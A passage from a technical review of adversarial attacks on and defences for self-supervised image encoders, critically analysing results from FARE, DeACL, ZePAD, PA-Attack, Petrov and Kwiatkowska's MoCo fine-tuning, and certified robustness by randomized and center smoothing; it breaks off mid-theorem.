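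Under untargeted attacks at 4/255, the more robust FARE encoder was still wrong on about two thirds of the images. LLaVA's caption score, which measures agreement with captions written by people, fell from 102 on clean images to 41 with this encoder, and from 116 to 3 with the original CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues write in their abstract that stealthy attacks by malicious third parties "are no longer possible" with their encoder. Their results support this claim for attacks that try to force an exact sentence, but not for attacks in general.

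FARE reduces clean accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. With a training budget of 4/255, accuracy fell from 74.9% to 70.4% on ImageNet, from 95.2% to 77.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 62.6% to 18.3% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. An encoder's publisher might not notice such a loss without testing on images unlike those used for fine-tuning.

FARE protected LLaVA well against attacks computed on the original CLIP. On images attacked this way at 4/255, LLaVA's caption score was 3 with the original encoder and 105 with the FARE encoder. A developer who fine-tunes an encoder privately may therefore get more protection than one who uses a robust encoder that attackers can also download.

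### Robustness on other tasks

Public encoders also serve systems that outline objects or estimate distances. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024) tested whether adversarial fine-tuning helps these systems too. It used DeACL, a label-free method from 2022 that resembles FARE. One term in DeACL's loss keeps clean representations close to the original encoder's, and a second term, with twice the weight, keeps attacked representations close to clean ones.

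They fine-tuned DINO, a self-supervised transformer, on ImageNet and ran two kinds of untargeted attack with a budget of 8/255. The embedding attack uses only the encoder and moves the representation as far as possible from the original. The task attack also uses the downstream model and directly increases that model's error. Each table cell gives the score before and after fine-tuning.

| Task | Clean images | Embedding attack | Task attack |
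|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 94% → 91% | 1% → 73% | 0% → 2% |
| Classification, STL10 (accuracy) | 98% → 97% | 0% → 83% | 0% → 23% |
| Outlining objects, PASCAL VOC (overlap with the true outlines, from 0 to 1) | 0.56 → 0.51 | 0.06 → 0.30 | 0.00 → 0.02 |
| Outlining objects, CityScapes (same measure) | 0.45 → 0.36 | 0.06 → 0.31 | 0.06 → 0.03 |
| Estimating depth (error, lower is better) | 0.61 → 0.68 | 1.28 → 0.92 | 1.79 → 1.71 |

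Kowalczuk and colleagues' results support their abstract's claim that adversarial fine-tuning significantly degrades clean performance on tasks other than classification, but not its claim that robust performance also degrades significantly. Robustness to the embedding attack improved on every task, and robustness to the task attack changed little, with a small decline on CityScapes.

After fine-tuning, the CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labeled 73% of images under the embedding attack and 2% under the task attack, with the same encoder and budget. Harmful perturbations existed for nearly every image, but the embedding attack missed most of them because it maximized the change in the embedding instead of the classifier's error. Like the embedding attack, impersonation doesn't use the classifier, but it does use a target image, which shows roughly where another class lies. The 73% may therefore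 overstate how well the encoder would resist impersonation.

Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest that DeACL did poorly against task attacks because they fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on other data, whereas the original DeACL experiments used CIFAR-10 throughout. The better result on STL10, whose pictures come from ImageNet, fits this explanation. If they are right, this is a problem for publishers, who can't know what data their users will have.

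### A combined defence and a new attack from 2026

Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, approach the problem from the developer's side. They cite an earlier defence that raised robust accuracy from 35.6% to 62.3% but cut clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%. To avoid this loss, their system, ZePAD, runs three encoders. Two are public encoders fine-tuned on attacked images, and the third is trained only on the developer's clean images. Each has its own classifier, and more confident classifiers get more say. If a classifier's highest class probability is $m$, its vote has a weight proportional to:

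$$m \, e^{3(m - 0.5)}$$

A classifier with 90% confidence gets about 3.7 times the weight of one with 60% confidence. The three encoders should complement each other, because the one trained on clean images tends to give more confident predictions on clean images, and the other two on attacked images.

ZePAD needs labels because its fine-tuning loss includes the classification error on attacked images. It therefore suits a developer with labelled data better than the publisher of a general encoder.

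Against AdvEncoder, the shared noise pattern described earlier, the defense reportedly raised average robust accuracy by 21 to 74 points over an undefended encoder, depending on the dataset, with a noise budget of 10/255. The largest gain was on photographs of house numbers, from 13.1% to 87.0%. Average clean accuracy usually rose too, by up to 32 points. The "zero sacrifice" in the title holds for most averages but not for every encoder. SupCon's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.2% to 92.4%.

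In one test that measured the parts of the defence separately, adversarial fine-tuning accounted for less than half of the robustness gain. With a DINO encoder and pictures of animals, robust accuracy was 35.5% without any defence, 59.4% with three encoders but no adversarial fine-tuning, and 74.7% with the full system. Using several encoders probably helps because perturbations don't always transfer between them. In the main tests, the attacker knew the public encoder's training method and dataset but didn't have the developer's modified system.

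Lei, Yang and Zhang define the attacks they defend against as non-targeted, and their main results measure only whether the classifier keeps the right label. These results therefore don't show how often an attacker could make ZePAD choose a particular class.

Attacks on encoders have improved too. *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an untargeted attack a direction. It averages the representations of groups of similar photographs to get 20 prototypes, then moves an image's representation away from its original position and towards the prototype it resembles least. On four datasets, adding the prototype increased the share of LLaVA's score lost to the attack by 1.7 to 3.8 percentage points. This modestly supports the view that attacks work better when they have a representation to move towards. However, a prototype averages many photographs, and the attacker wants worse answers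 rather than a particular class.

The main experiments in PA-Attack test LLaVA and OpenFlamingo only with their ordinary encoders, not adversarially trained ones. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, the attack cut LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 to 6.1. LLaVA with the more robust FARE encoder scored 57.1 at the same budget, but under Schlarmann and colleagues' own attack, so that result doesn't show how well the encoder would withstand PA-Attack.

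## What adversarial fine-tuning did to the impersonation rate

Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested a defence against impersonation, whereas most of the defences in the previous section faced attackers who wanted any wrong answer or one exact sentence. They trained two published encoders further with attacked images added, then ran the cat-and-dog test on them. They report in their abstract that this halved the attack's success rate for MoCo v2. In the full results, however, the gain was much smaller against longer attacks, and the second encoder, MoCo v3, became more vulnerable to impersonation.

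### Ten more passes through ImageNet

The MoCo v2 encoder had already made 200 passes through ImageNet's photographs. Petrov and Kwiatkowska trained it for 10 more on four consumer graphics cards, still without labels. They did this three times with three different training attacks, which gave them three new encoders called TAR, UNTAR and L-PGD. According to their pseudocode, one training step goes as follows:

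1. Take a batch of 192 photographs and make two random views of each, a query view and a key view.
2. Attack the query views, using the encoder's current weights. For TAR, the attack moves each query view's representation towards that of the previous photograph in the batch. For UNTAR, it moves the representation away from where it started. For L-PGD, it alters the whole batch of query views to raise MoCo's own training loss.
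3. Compute representations of the clean and the attacked query views, which gives 384 queries.
4. Compute the keys with the momentum encoder, from the clean key views only.
5. Compare each query with its own photograph's key and with the older keys in the queue, and adjust the encoder's weights to lower the average loss.
6. Update the momentum encoder slightly, add the new keys to the queue and drop the oldest.

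If $\ell$ is MoCo's contrastive loss, $q_i$ the clean query for photograph $i$, $\hat{q}_i$ the attacked one and $k_i$ the key, the encoder learns to minimize:

$$\frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\, \ell(q_i, k_i) + \ell(\hat{q}_i, k_i) \,\big]$$

The second term, the only addition to ordinary MoCo training, rewards the encoder for matching an attacked view of a cat with a clean view of the same cat. Clean and attacked queries count equally, and Petrov and Kwiatkowska suggest that a different balance might have preserved more accuracy.

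TAR gave the least protection against impersonation, even though it trains on the attack that most resembles it. The pseudocode suggests a possible reason. A batch's keys join the queue only after the weight update, so the attack's target photograph is not among the negatives, and nothing in the loss pushes the attacked cat away from the particular dog it was imitating. L-PGD's attack, by contrast, raises the same loss that the weight update then lowers, so both act on the same comparison. This can't be the whole explanation, because UNTAR's attack doesn't use the training loss either, and UNTAR did about as well as L-PGD against impersonation.

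All three encoders became less useful on ordinary images. A linear probe on MoCo v2 classified 67.4% of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with 60.2% for TAR, 59.9% for UNTAR and 57.2% for L-PGD. The losses were smaller on images without their fine detail, where MoCo v2 scored 62.2%, TAR 58.6%, UNTAR 58.2% and L-PGD 55.4%. The new encoders therefore seem to depend less on fine detail, where an attacker can hide changes most easily. Their lower accuracy on ordinary images may explain some of this difference, but Petrov and Kwiatkowska point out that ordinary encoders with similar accuracy, such as PixPro, lose much more when the fine detail is missing.

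### A halved rate for the shortest attack

The table shows the share of attacks that made the probe assign the target's class.

| Attack steps | MoCo v2 | TAR | UNTAR | L-PGD | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.2% | 18.9% | 15.7% | 15.2% | 19.0 points |
| 10 | 62.8% | 60.1% | 56.3% | 54.6% | 8.2 points |
| 30 | 74.4% | 75.1% | 69.5% | 70.0% | 4.9 points |
| 50 | 76.4% | 76.2% | 71.8% | 71.9% | 4.6 points |

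The "2-fold decrease" in the abstract is true only of the first row. The body of the paper attributes it to a 5-step attack, but the published results include no 5-step rate, and the decrease fits the 3-step figures instead. At 10 steps the best encoder reduces the rate by about an eighth. TAR matches the original encoder at 50 steps and is slightly worse at 30. Petrov and Kwiatkowska say in their results that the 50-step rate is similar to MoCo v2's, but the abstract doesn't mention this.

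An attacker can make up for most of the difference by running the attack for longer. If we interpolate linearly between the measured points, the new encoders reach MoCo v2's 3-step impersonation rate after about 6 steps, and its 10-step rate after 14 to 21. The fine-tuning therefore roughly doubles the number of steps the attacker needs, which adds perhaps a second of computing time per image.

UNTAR and L-PGD still have a small advantage over MoCo v2. It is almost the same at 50 steps as at 30, so it may last. Petrov and Kwiatkowska don't give the number of images, so it is unclear whether the advantage is larger than chance would produce. With 1,000 attacked images per encoder, the difference would have a standard error of about 2 points, and a gap of 4.6 points would probably be real. With 200 images, the standard error would be over 4 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance.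 The test's filter also gave the less accurate encoders a somewhat different selection of cats and dogs.

Even if the gain is real, it is smaller than the loss of accuracy on clean images. UNTAR loses 7.5 points of clean accuracy and lowers the success rate of the 50-step attack by 4.6 points. L-PGD loses 10.2 points and lowers the attack's success rate by 4.5, while TAR loses 7.2 and barely lowers it at all. An attacker with two target photographs would regain most of the success that UNTAR prevents. If the two attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 92% of the time against UNTAR, compared with 94% against the original encoder.

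A developer worried only about short attacks could have done better by choosing a different encoder. MAE, trained without attacked images, had impersonation rates of 12.5% at 3 steps and 43.2% at 10, lower than all three fine-tuned versions of MoCo v2. Its probe classified 71.8% of clean images correctly. However, MAE is a much larger network, and its impersonation rate was 83.9% at 50 steps. UNTAR and L-PGD had the lowest rates in the study against the longest attack.

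### How far three steps can move an image

Petrov and Kwiatkowska don't give the step size for the impersonation rates, so the number of steps is hard to interpret. The size may be 0.01, as in their sample pictures with a budget of 0.10, or 0.001, as in their label-free measures.

| Attack steps | Farthest move from the random start, step size 0.01 | Farthest move, step size 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
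| 3 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 30 | 0.20 (the full width of the budget) | 0.030 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.050 |

The results themselves suggest that the impersonation test used the larger steps. After 10 steps of 0.001 with a budget of 0.10, TAR's attacked images had a median of 87% of the original distance to their targets left, over 1,000 random photographs. Suppose a classifier separates only cats from dogs, and each attack moves one photograph's representation straight toward the other's. As an earlier section showed, the cat passes for a dog only if the fraction of the distance left is below $a/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the classifier's lead on the dog photograph and $b$ its lead on the cat photograph. For the opposite attack, the limit is $b/(a+b)$. The limits add up to 1, so at most one of the two attacks can succeed when more than half of the distance remains. The impersonation rate,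 which averages over both directions, would then be at most 50%.

TAR's published 10-step rate is 60.1%. With 87% of the distance left, even one success in each pair would require a lead on the target nearly seven times as large as the lead on the source. This isn't proof, because real attacks don't follow straight lines and random photographs aren't cats and dogs, but a step size of 0.01 is much easier to reconcile with the rates. Petrov and Kwiatkowska say they released their code, which should contain the actual values.

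If the step size was 0.01, the 3-step attack could move each pixel value by at most 0.03, after a random start that had already changed it by 0.05 on average. Most of the change in the image would then have been random noise, which does little to imitate a dog. The halved rate would therefore have been measured with an attack that used little of its perturbation budget for impersonation.

The experiment doesn't show whether the fine-tuned encoders resist attackers who must keep their changes within 0.03, or about 8 levels out of 255, a common budget in robustness tests. They may, but an attacker with that budget could take hundreds of tiny steps, correcting the direction each time, and would probably find a much better perturbation than three large steps do. To measure this, someone would have to fix the attack at, say, 200 steps and vary the budget.

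### The label-free measures improved much more

The fine-tuning looks almost completely successful on the measures that use no classifier. Overlap risk, the chance that two attacked images cross over in representation space, fell from 91.8% to 0.0% for all three versions. Under the untargeted attack, the share of altered images whose nearest neighbour was still their own original rose from 0% to 17.0% for TAR, 35.6% for UNTAR and 64.4% for L-PGD.

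The fall in overlap risk is hard to compare with the impersonation rate because the attacks differed so much in strength. The overlap estimate used 10 steps of 0.001, while the impersonation attack could probably move a pixel value ten times as far in the same number of steps. Finding no overlap in 1,000 pairs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, though this matters much less than the difference in attack strength. Even a true overlap rate of zero wouldn't rule out impersonation, which can succeed without overlap.

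Petrov and Kwiatkowska also compared how far an untargeted attack moved an image with the distances between random pairs of photographs. After 50 steps with a budget of 0.05, the typical attacked image on MoCo v2 had moved farther than the distance between 99.9% of random pairs. The figure was 75.4% for TAR, 30.4% for UNTAR and 3.4% for L-PGD. By this measure L-PGD is far more stable than UNTAR, but the extra stability gave no measurable protection against the longest impersonation attack. At 50 steps, the impersonation rate was 71.9% for L-PGD and 71.8% for UNTAR.

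Petrov and Kwiatkowska also write that their worst fine-tuned MoCo v2 encoder beats the best ordinary encoder on every label-free measure. In their main comparison of ResNet-50 encoders, this is true of every measure except breakaway risk, the chance that an altered image ends up closer to an unrelated photograph than to its original. That risk is 0.049% for the fine-tuned TAR encoder and 0.039% for ordinary SimCLR.

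### The opposite result for MoCo v3

Petrov and Kwiatkowska fine-tuned MoCo v3, a small transformer, for 10 passes with the same three kinds of attack and the same settings. All three versions had higher impersonation rates than the original at every length of attack.

| Attack steps | MoCo v3 | TAR | UNTAR | L-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.0% | 38.3% | 29.7% | 22.7% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 77.5% | 75.1% | 76.0% |
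| 30 | 82.7% | 93.4% | 93.1% | 92.9% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 95.6% | 95.4% | 95.4% |

After 50 steps, attacks failed 9.8% of the time on the original encoder and less than half as often on the fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning therefore raised the impersonation rate by about 5 points, slightly more than the largest reduction for MoCo v2. This result should carry about as much weight against the defence as the MoCo v2 result carries for it.

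The original MoCo v3's rates in the first two rows may be a copying error, because they match SimSiam's exactly. If the true rates were higher, fine-tuning might have done less harm against short attacks, or none. The rates at 30 and 50 steps don't have this problem, and they show the same reversal.

The paper's main text and abstract cover only MoCo v2. In the appendix, Petrov and Kwiatkowska acknowledge that the fine-tuned MoCo v3 encoders are less robust to impersonation and call this a question for future work. They still announce the release of both sets of encoders as more robust replacements for the originals. Replacing MoCo v3 with one of these versions would be a mistake for a developer concerned about impersonation.

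A publisher who relied on label-free measures could easily have missed the problem:

| Measure | MoCo v2 | Its three fine-tuned versions | MoCo v3 | Its three fine-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap risk | 91.8% | 0.0% | 62.8% | 4.4% to 9.6% |
| Distance left after 50 steps of 0.001, budget 0.05 | 20.5% | 62.8% to 71.6% | 20.3% | 26.2% to 31.3% |
| Breakaway risk | 0.254% | 0.000% to 0.049% | 0.230% | 0.285% to 0.406% |
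| Impersonation rate, 50 steps | 76.4% | 71.8% to 76.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% to 95.6% |

For MoCo v3, the two measures based on targeted attacks improved while the impersonation rate got worse. Breakaway risk rose along with the impersonation rate, but it concerns untargeted attacks, and with so few encoders the agreement may be due to chance.

It seems odd that an attack could leave an image farther from its target and still fool the classifier more often. In the straight-line example, an attack that leaves 20% of the distance succeeds when the classifier's lead on the target is at least a quarter of its lead on the source. If 31% is left, the lead on the target must be almost half the lead on the source, so impersonation should have become harder. The distances come from random pairs of photographs, which seldom match a cat with a dog, so fine-tuning may have brought cats and dogs closer together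 while keeping most other photographs apart. Alternatively, the improvement may disappear once the attack can move the image farther. With a budget of 0.10, L-PGD left 15 points more of the distance than the original after 5 steps of 0.001 but under 3 points more after 50, and the impersonation test probably went well beyond that. Distances for the attacked cats and dogs would help to decide between these explanations, but Petrov and Kwiatkowska report none.

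### Why MoCo v3 may have become easier to attack

Petrov and Kwiatkowska suggest that the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, may have been too low. They note that fine-tuning lowered MoCo v3's accuracy by only 0.7 to 3.3 points, much less than MoCo v2's, as if the training had been less aggressive. But they also report raising the learning rate tenfold, from 0.00015 to 0.0015. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the higher rate could still be too low.

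A low learning rate would explain a lack of improvement better than it explains a decline. If the weights had hardly changed, the fine-tuned encoders should have behaved much like the original, with impersonation rates close to 90.2% after 50 steps and an overlap risk near 62.8%. Instead, overlap risk fell below 10%, so the training clearly altered the encoders. A low learning rate could still be the cause if an encoder gets worse before it gets better and training stopped while it was worse. The learning rate may also have been too high and damaged some of the structure that had separated cats from dogs, although the small loss of accuracy makes severe damage unlikely.

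They also suggest that transformers may be harder to fine-tune in this way than convolutional networks like ResNet-50, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. But Kowalczuk and colleagues found that fine-tuning made DINO, also a transformer, more robust, so the difficulty is less likely to apply to transformers in general. Because their attacks were untargeted, DINO might still have become more vulnerable to impersonation.

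The two MoCo encoders also differ in how they learn, and this difference gets less attention in the paper than it deserves. MoCo v3 trains with an extra network, the predictor, on top of the encoder. If $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the predictor's outputs for two clean views and $\hat{q}$ its output for the attacked first view, and $k_0$, $k_1$ and $\hat{k}$ are the matching keys, the pseudocode gives this loss:

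$$\ell(q_0, k_1) + \ell(q_1, k_0) + \ell(\hat{q}, k_1) + \ell(q_1, \hat{k})$$

The last term pulls the clean image's representation towards the attacked image's key. In the MoCo v2 recipe, the keys always come from clean images, so attacked images move towards clean ones, not the reverse. Training a clean cat image to resemble a successfully attacked one in representation could plausibly weaken the separation between classes.

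The training attack for MoCo v3 also targets the predictor's output, whereas the impersonation test targets the encoder's. The predictor could learn to ignore the changes that the attack causes while the encoder's output still changes as much as before. Developers discard the predictor after training, so they would lose that protection. MoCo v2 also has extra layers during training, so this may explain only part of the difference.

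A few fairly small experiments would separate these explanations. The most useful would be a control that the study lacks for both encoders, with 10 more passes at the same learning rate and batch size but no attacked images. If MoCo v3's impersonation rate rose just as much, the attacked images wouldn't be the cause. Repeating the run at several learning rates would test the first explanation, which predicts that the impersonation rate falls below the original encoder's at some higher learning rate. Applying the MoCo v3 recipe to the ResNet-50 version of MoCo v3 would test the second. If that encoder also became easier to attack, the recipe would be at fault, not the transformer. Removing the last term of the loss would show whether attacked keys cause the increase.

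### Whether a person would notice the attack

In a second defence of their MoCo v2 result, Petrov and Kwiatkowska acknowledge that long attacks still succeed about as often as before, but say that the attacked images now contain stronger and more meaningful distortions, which a human auditor could detect. In their sample pictures, the changes that fool ordinary encoders look like noise, while those that fool the fine-tuned MoCo v2 encoders have more structure, and some resemble features of the target animal.

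If an encoder ignores noise, an attack can make it represent a cat as a dog only by changing features the encoder uses, such as the shape of an ear or a muzzle. The more the encoder depends on the features that people use, the more the attack has to change what people see. If the visible change is large enough, the image no longer counts as an impersonation attack under the study's threat model, which allows only changes that leave the image's meaning the same to a viewer.

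But the evidence is a small set of pictures for each encoder, and the study reports no test with human viewers. The filter also makes the pictures differ from encoder to encoder, so a reader can't compare attacks on the same cat. And at a budget of 0.10, the noise that fools ordinary encoders may be visible too. The argument holds only if people notice the structured changes more often than the noise, and nobody has measured how often they notice either one.

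Suppose a reviewer checks every image but never notices the noise in attacks on the original MoCo v2, so 76.4% of 50-step attacks get through. With L-PGD, the rate before review is 71.9%, so the reviewer would have to catch about 47% of the successful attacks to halve the original rate to 38.2%. If the reviewer also caught some attacks on the original model, the share needed to halve its rate would be higher. A system that checks only one image in a hundred would get almost no benefit.

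The attacker can respond by computing attacks on many source and target photographs and submitting the most natural-looking result. They can also stop as soon as the representation is close enough to the target's, or use a smaller budget. The sample pictures come from attacks that always ran for 50 steps with the full budget of 0.10, so they are probably more conspicuous than a careful attacker's would be.

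A proper test would show people a mixture of clean images and successful attacks on the original and fine-tuned encoders, all made from the same photographs. The viewers would say whether each image had been altered and which animal it showed. Their error rate on the clean images matters too, because an auditor who rejects many genuine photographs is of little use. If viewers caught most attacks on the fine-tuned encoders and few on the original, Petrov and Kwiatkowska would be right that the nearly unchanged success rate understates the benefit. Their argument wouldn't apply to MoCo v3, because they report that attacks on its fine-tuned versions don't show the same meaningful changes.

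### Whether longer training would help

The fine-tuning lasted ten passes, compared with 200 in MoCo v2's original training. Petrov and Kwiatkowska expect that using attacked images for all 200 passes would reduce the impersonation rate further. No such run appears to have followed, and no other team seems to have published a replication of the MoCo v2 gain or the MoCo v3 reversal. The nearest later test is by Kowalczuk and colleagues, but it used a different encoder and training method and did not measure impersonation.

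The training time may be one reason. Running a 10-step attack in every training step would make the original 53-hour run take roughly seven to ten times as long, or two to three weeks on the same eight-GPU machine. That is a lot of computing time for a university group but little for a company that publishes encoders.

The length of training may not be what limits the result. The Robust CLIP encoder of Schlarmann and colleagues gained a great deal of robustness in two passes through ImageNet, although they tested it with much smaller budgets and a harder goal for the attacker. The strength of the attack used in training may matter more. Petrov and Kwiatkowska don't give the number of steps, the step size or the budget of their training attacks. If those attacks were short, the encoders may have learned to resist mainly short attacks, which would fit the large gain at 3 steps and the small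 one at 50. More passes with the same attack might then reduce the 3-step rate further but leave the 50-step rate above 70%. An experiment that varied the training attack's length and the number of passes separately could show which matters, if it tested every encoder with an attack long enough for the success rate to level off.

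## What a robustness certificate guarantees for an encoder

A failed attack is weak evidence that an encoder is safe, because a better attack may succeed. In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran two gradient attacks on the same protected CLIP encoder, with the same limit on how much each image could be changed. Both attacks tried to move each image's representation away from its original representation. After ordinary PGD, 79.8% of the representations still had a cosine similarity above 0.5 to the original. After APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, only 5.4% did. A tester who had run only PGD would have concluded that the encoder was fairly robust.

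Longer attacks don't fully solve this problem, because gradient masking can stall them too. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that stronger attackers broke many defences that had looked robust in tests. A certificate doesn't depend on any particular attack, because it covers every change up to a given size. But certification can underestimate an encoder's robustness, because the proof method may be too weak. A missing certificate therefore doesn't show that an encoder is vulnerable, whereas a successful attack does.

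Exact methods can decide for each image whether a harmful change exists. When Cohen and colleagues wrote, nobody had made them work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the numbers passed between layers), and ResNet-50 computes millions. The certificates in this section come from running the network on many noisy copies of an image and studying the outputs, which takes less computation.

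### Randomized smoothing and the predicted class

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$. To classify an image, $g$ adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs $f$ on many such copies and outputs the most frequent class. Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ assigns a noisy copy to the most frequent class and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ gives the same answer for every altered image within this distance of the original:

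$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. If σ is 0.25, $p_A$ is 0.9 and $p_B$ is 0.1, the radius is 0.32.

The proof bounds how much an attacker can change the noisy copies as a group. Moving the image by 0.25 moves the whole cloud of copies by 0.25, and the old and new clouds still overlap heavily. The worst possible classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. Even then, the leading class's share falls only from 90% to $\Phi(1.28 - 1)$, or 61%, so it keeps its majority. Cohen and colleagues also showed that nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

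The true probabilities are unknown in practice, so Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the leading class and 100,000 more to compute a lower limit for $p_A$, with at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a wrong certificate. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image with a ResNet-50. Classifying without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier gave no answer for 12% of images because no class was far enough ahead. An attacker can block an answer, even inside the certified radius, by moving an image to where two classes are nearly tied.

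The classifier $f$ must also work on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on them. Their best ImageNet classifier for a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of clean images correctly, and they could certify a correct answer at that radius for 49% of images. For a radius of 2, they could certify a correct answer for 19%.

Researchers often summarize such results by the average certified radius, which is the mean radius over a test set with misclassified images counted as zero. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2022) averages over correctly classified images only, which gives a higher average. The paper compares three smoothed classifiers on STL10, which has 5,000 labelled training images. The last column of the table is the product of the paper's accuracy and radius figures, which puts the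 results on the usual scale.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Mean radius, correct images only | Mean radius, errors counted as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on raw pixels | 27.2% | 0.295 | 0.08 |
| ResNet-18, trained from scratch | 61.0% | 0.625 | 0.38 |
| CLIP encoder, fine-tuned | 61.2% | 1.482 | 0.91 |

The pretrained encoder more than doubled the certified radius at the same accuracy as the ResNet-18. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the quality of its features, which make the classifier more accurate on noisy images. The comparison can't isolate the effect of self-supervised training, because CLIP is also a different kind of network and learned from 400 million captioned pictures. The gain also depended on fine-tuning. A linear probe on the frozen encoder had much lower accuracy and smaller radii, a drawback for developers who use public encoders without fine-tuning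 them. Even in the best case, smoothing substantially reduced accuracy. By comparison, a linear probe on the same encoder reached 97.9% accuracy on STL10 under bagging, a defence against tampered training data that adds no noise to the images.

A class certificate guarantees that no perturbation within a given radius changes an image's predicted label, so it also rules out impersonation within that radius. But it applies only to one encoder paired with one classifier, so the publisher of an encoder needs a certificate for the representation itself.

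### The size of a certified change

These certificates limit the Euclidean length of the whole change, while the perturbation budget in the impersonation tests limits the change to each pixel value separately. The two measures differ greatly for large images. If an attacker changes all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image by the same amount, the Euclidean length of the change is about 388 times that amount.

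| Change to every pixel value | Euclidean length |
|---|---|
| 1 level out of 255 | 1.5 |
| 8 levels | 12.2 |
| ε = 0.05 | 19.4 |
| ε = 0.10 | 38.8 |

A radius of 0.5 therefore doesn't cover an attack that invisibly changes every value by one level, though it does cover larger changes to a few pixels. According to Cohen and colleagues, a change of length 1 could alter 1,000 pixels by 8 levels or ten pixels by 80.

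The radii are small even though the classifier copes with a lot of random noise, because an attacker can put the whole change into the direction that most affects the classifier's output. With σ = 0.25, the noise added to one image has a length of about 97, but its standard deviation in any single direction is only 0.25.

More samples hardly help. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same class, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ, because the sample could have missed a rare wrong answer. To certify a budget of ε = 0.05 on a 224-by-224 image, a developer would need a σ of about 5. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so that much noise would hide nearly all the detail in the image. A certificate from this method therefore can't rule out the attacks in the cat-and-dog test, however robust the encoder is.

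### Center smoothing and the representation

A representation is a list of numbers, so noisy copies can't vote on it. Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, replace the vote with the centre of a small ball that holds at least half of the copies' outputs. Their method works for any function whose outputs have a suitable distance between them. With their usual settings, the smoothed encoder computes its output as follows:

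1. Make 10,000 noisy copies of the image and compute a representation of each.
2. For each of these representations, find the median distance to all the others. Pick the one with the smallest median as the centre, and use that median as the ball's radius.
3. Make 10,000 fresh copies and check how many of their representations fall inside the ball. If the share is below about 47%, give no answer.
4. Otherwise, output the centre as the image's representation.

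To certify that output against changes of length up to ε, the program continues:

5. Make a million more noisy copies and measure how far their representations lie from the centre.
6. Find the distance $\hat{R}$ that contains slightly more than the following share of them, where the extra allows for sampling error:

$$p = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.55) + \epsilon/\sigma\big)$$

7. Report $3\hat{R}$ as the farthest that any permitted change can move the output.

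If ε and σ are both 0.25, the share in step 6 is about 87%. If that share of the copies lies within a distance of 2 from the centre, an attacker can move the smoothed representation by at most 6.

The argument is simplest if we assume the smallest possible ball and no sampling error. The original ball of radius $R$ holds such a large share of the copies that it still holds more than half of them after the attacker moves the image. The smallest ball that holds at least half of the attacked image's copies therefore has a radius of at most $R$. Together the two balls hold more than 100% of the copies, so they must share at least one point. That point is within $R$ of both centres, so the centres are at most $2R$ apart. The method in step 2 can find a ball up to twice as wide as the smallest, which raises the bound to $3R$. Kumar and Goldstein mention an existing algorithm for Euclidean distance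 that would bring the factor close to 2.

They set the confidence level at 99%, so across 1,000 images, up to 10 certificates could be wrong on average. They report that certifying one example takes one to three minutes on one graphics card, but the time depends on the encoder. At the speed of Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50, processing the million or so copies would take nearly 20 minutes per image. Even with a million copies, the method can only certify changes up to about 2.8σ, because beyond that the share required in step 6 exceeds 100%.

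Kumar and Goldstein tested center smoothing on face detection, image reconstruction and image generation. For changes of length up to 0.5, they could guarantee that a face detector's box on an attacked photograph would typically overlap at least 80% with its box on the clean one. They did not test self-supervised encoders. Petrov and Kwiatkowska applied center smoothing to these encoders and found that their fine-tuned versions of MoCo v2 had better certificates than the original. They express the certified distance as a percentile of the distances between random pairs of photographs, because a distance of 6 may be large for one encoder and small for another.

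Petrov and Kwiatkowska also cite concurrent work by Wang and Liu, *Robustness Verification for Contrastive Learning* (2022). Their method, RVCL, evaluates robustness without labels too, but focuses on contrastive encoders such as MoCo. Center smoothing needs only the encoder's outputs for noisy copies of an input, so it works for non-contrastive encoders such as MAE as well.

Center smoothing gives a much weaker guarantee with cosine distance. Its proof relies on the triangle inequality, by which a detour through a third point can't be shorter than the direct route. Cosine distance satisfies only a looser version, which raises the factor from 3 to 10. A developer can avoid this by scaling all representations to length 1 and using Euclidean distance.

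### Feature-space smoothing and a bound on cosine similarity

Xia and colleagues certify cosine similarity directly. They scale each representation to length 1, and their smoothed encoder $\hat{f}$ outputs the average representation of the noisy copies. The certificate depends on a score for how well the original encoder $f$ copes with noise:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \text{mean cosine similarity of } f(x + \text{noise}) \text{ and } f(x)\big)$$

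The score runs from 0 to 1, and a mean similarity of 0.8 gives a score of 0.9. For an attacked image $x'$ within a distance ε of $x$, the theorem states:

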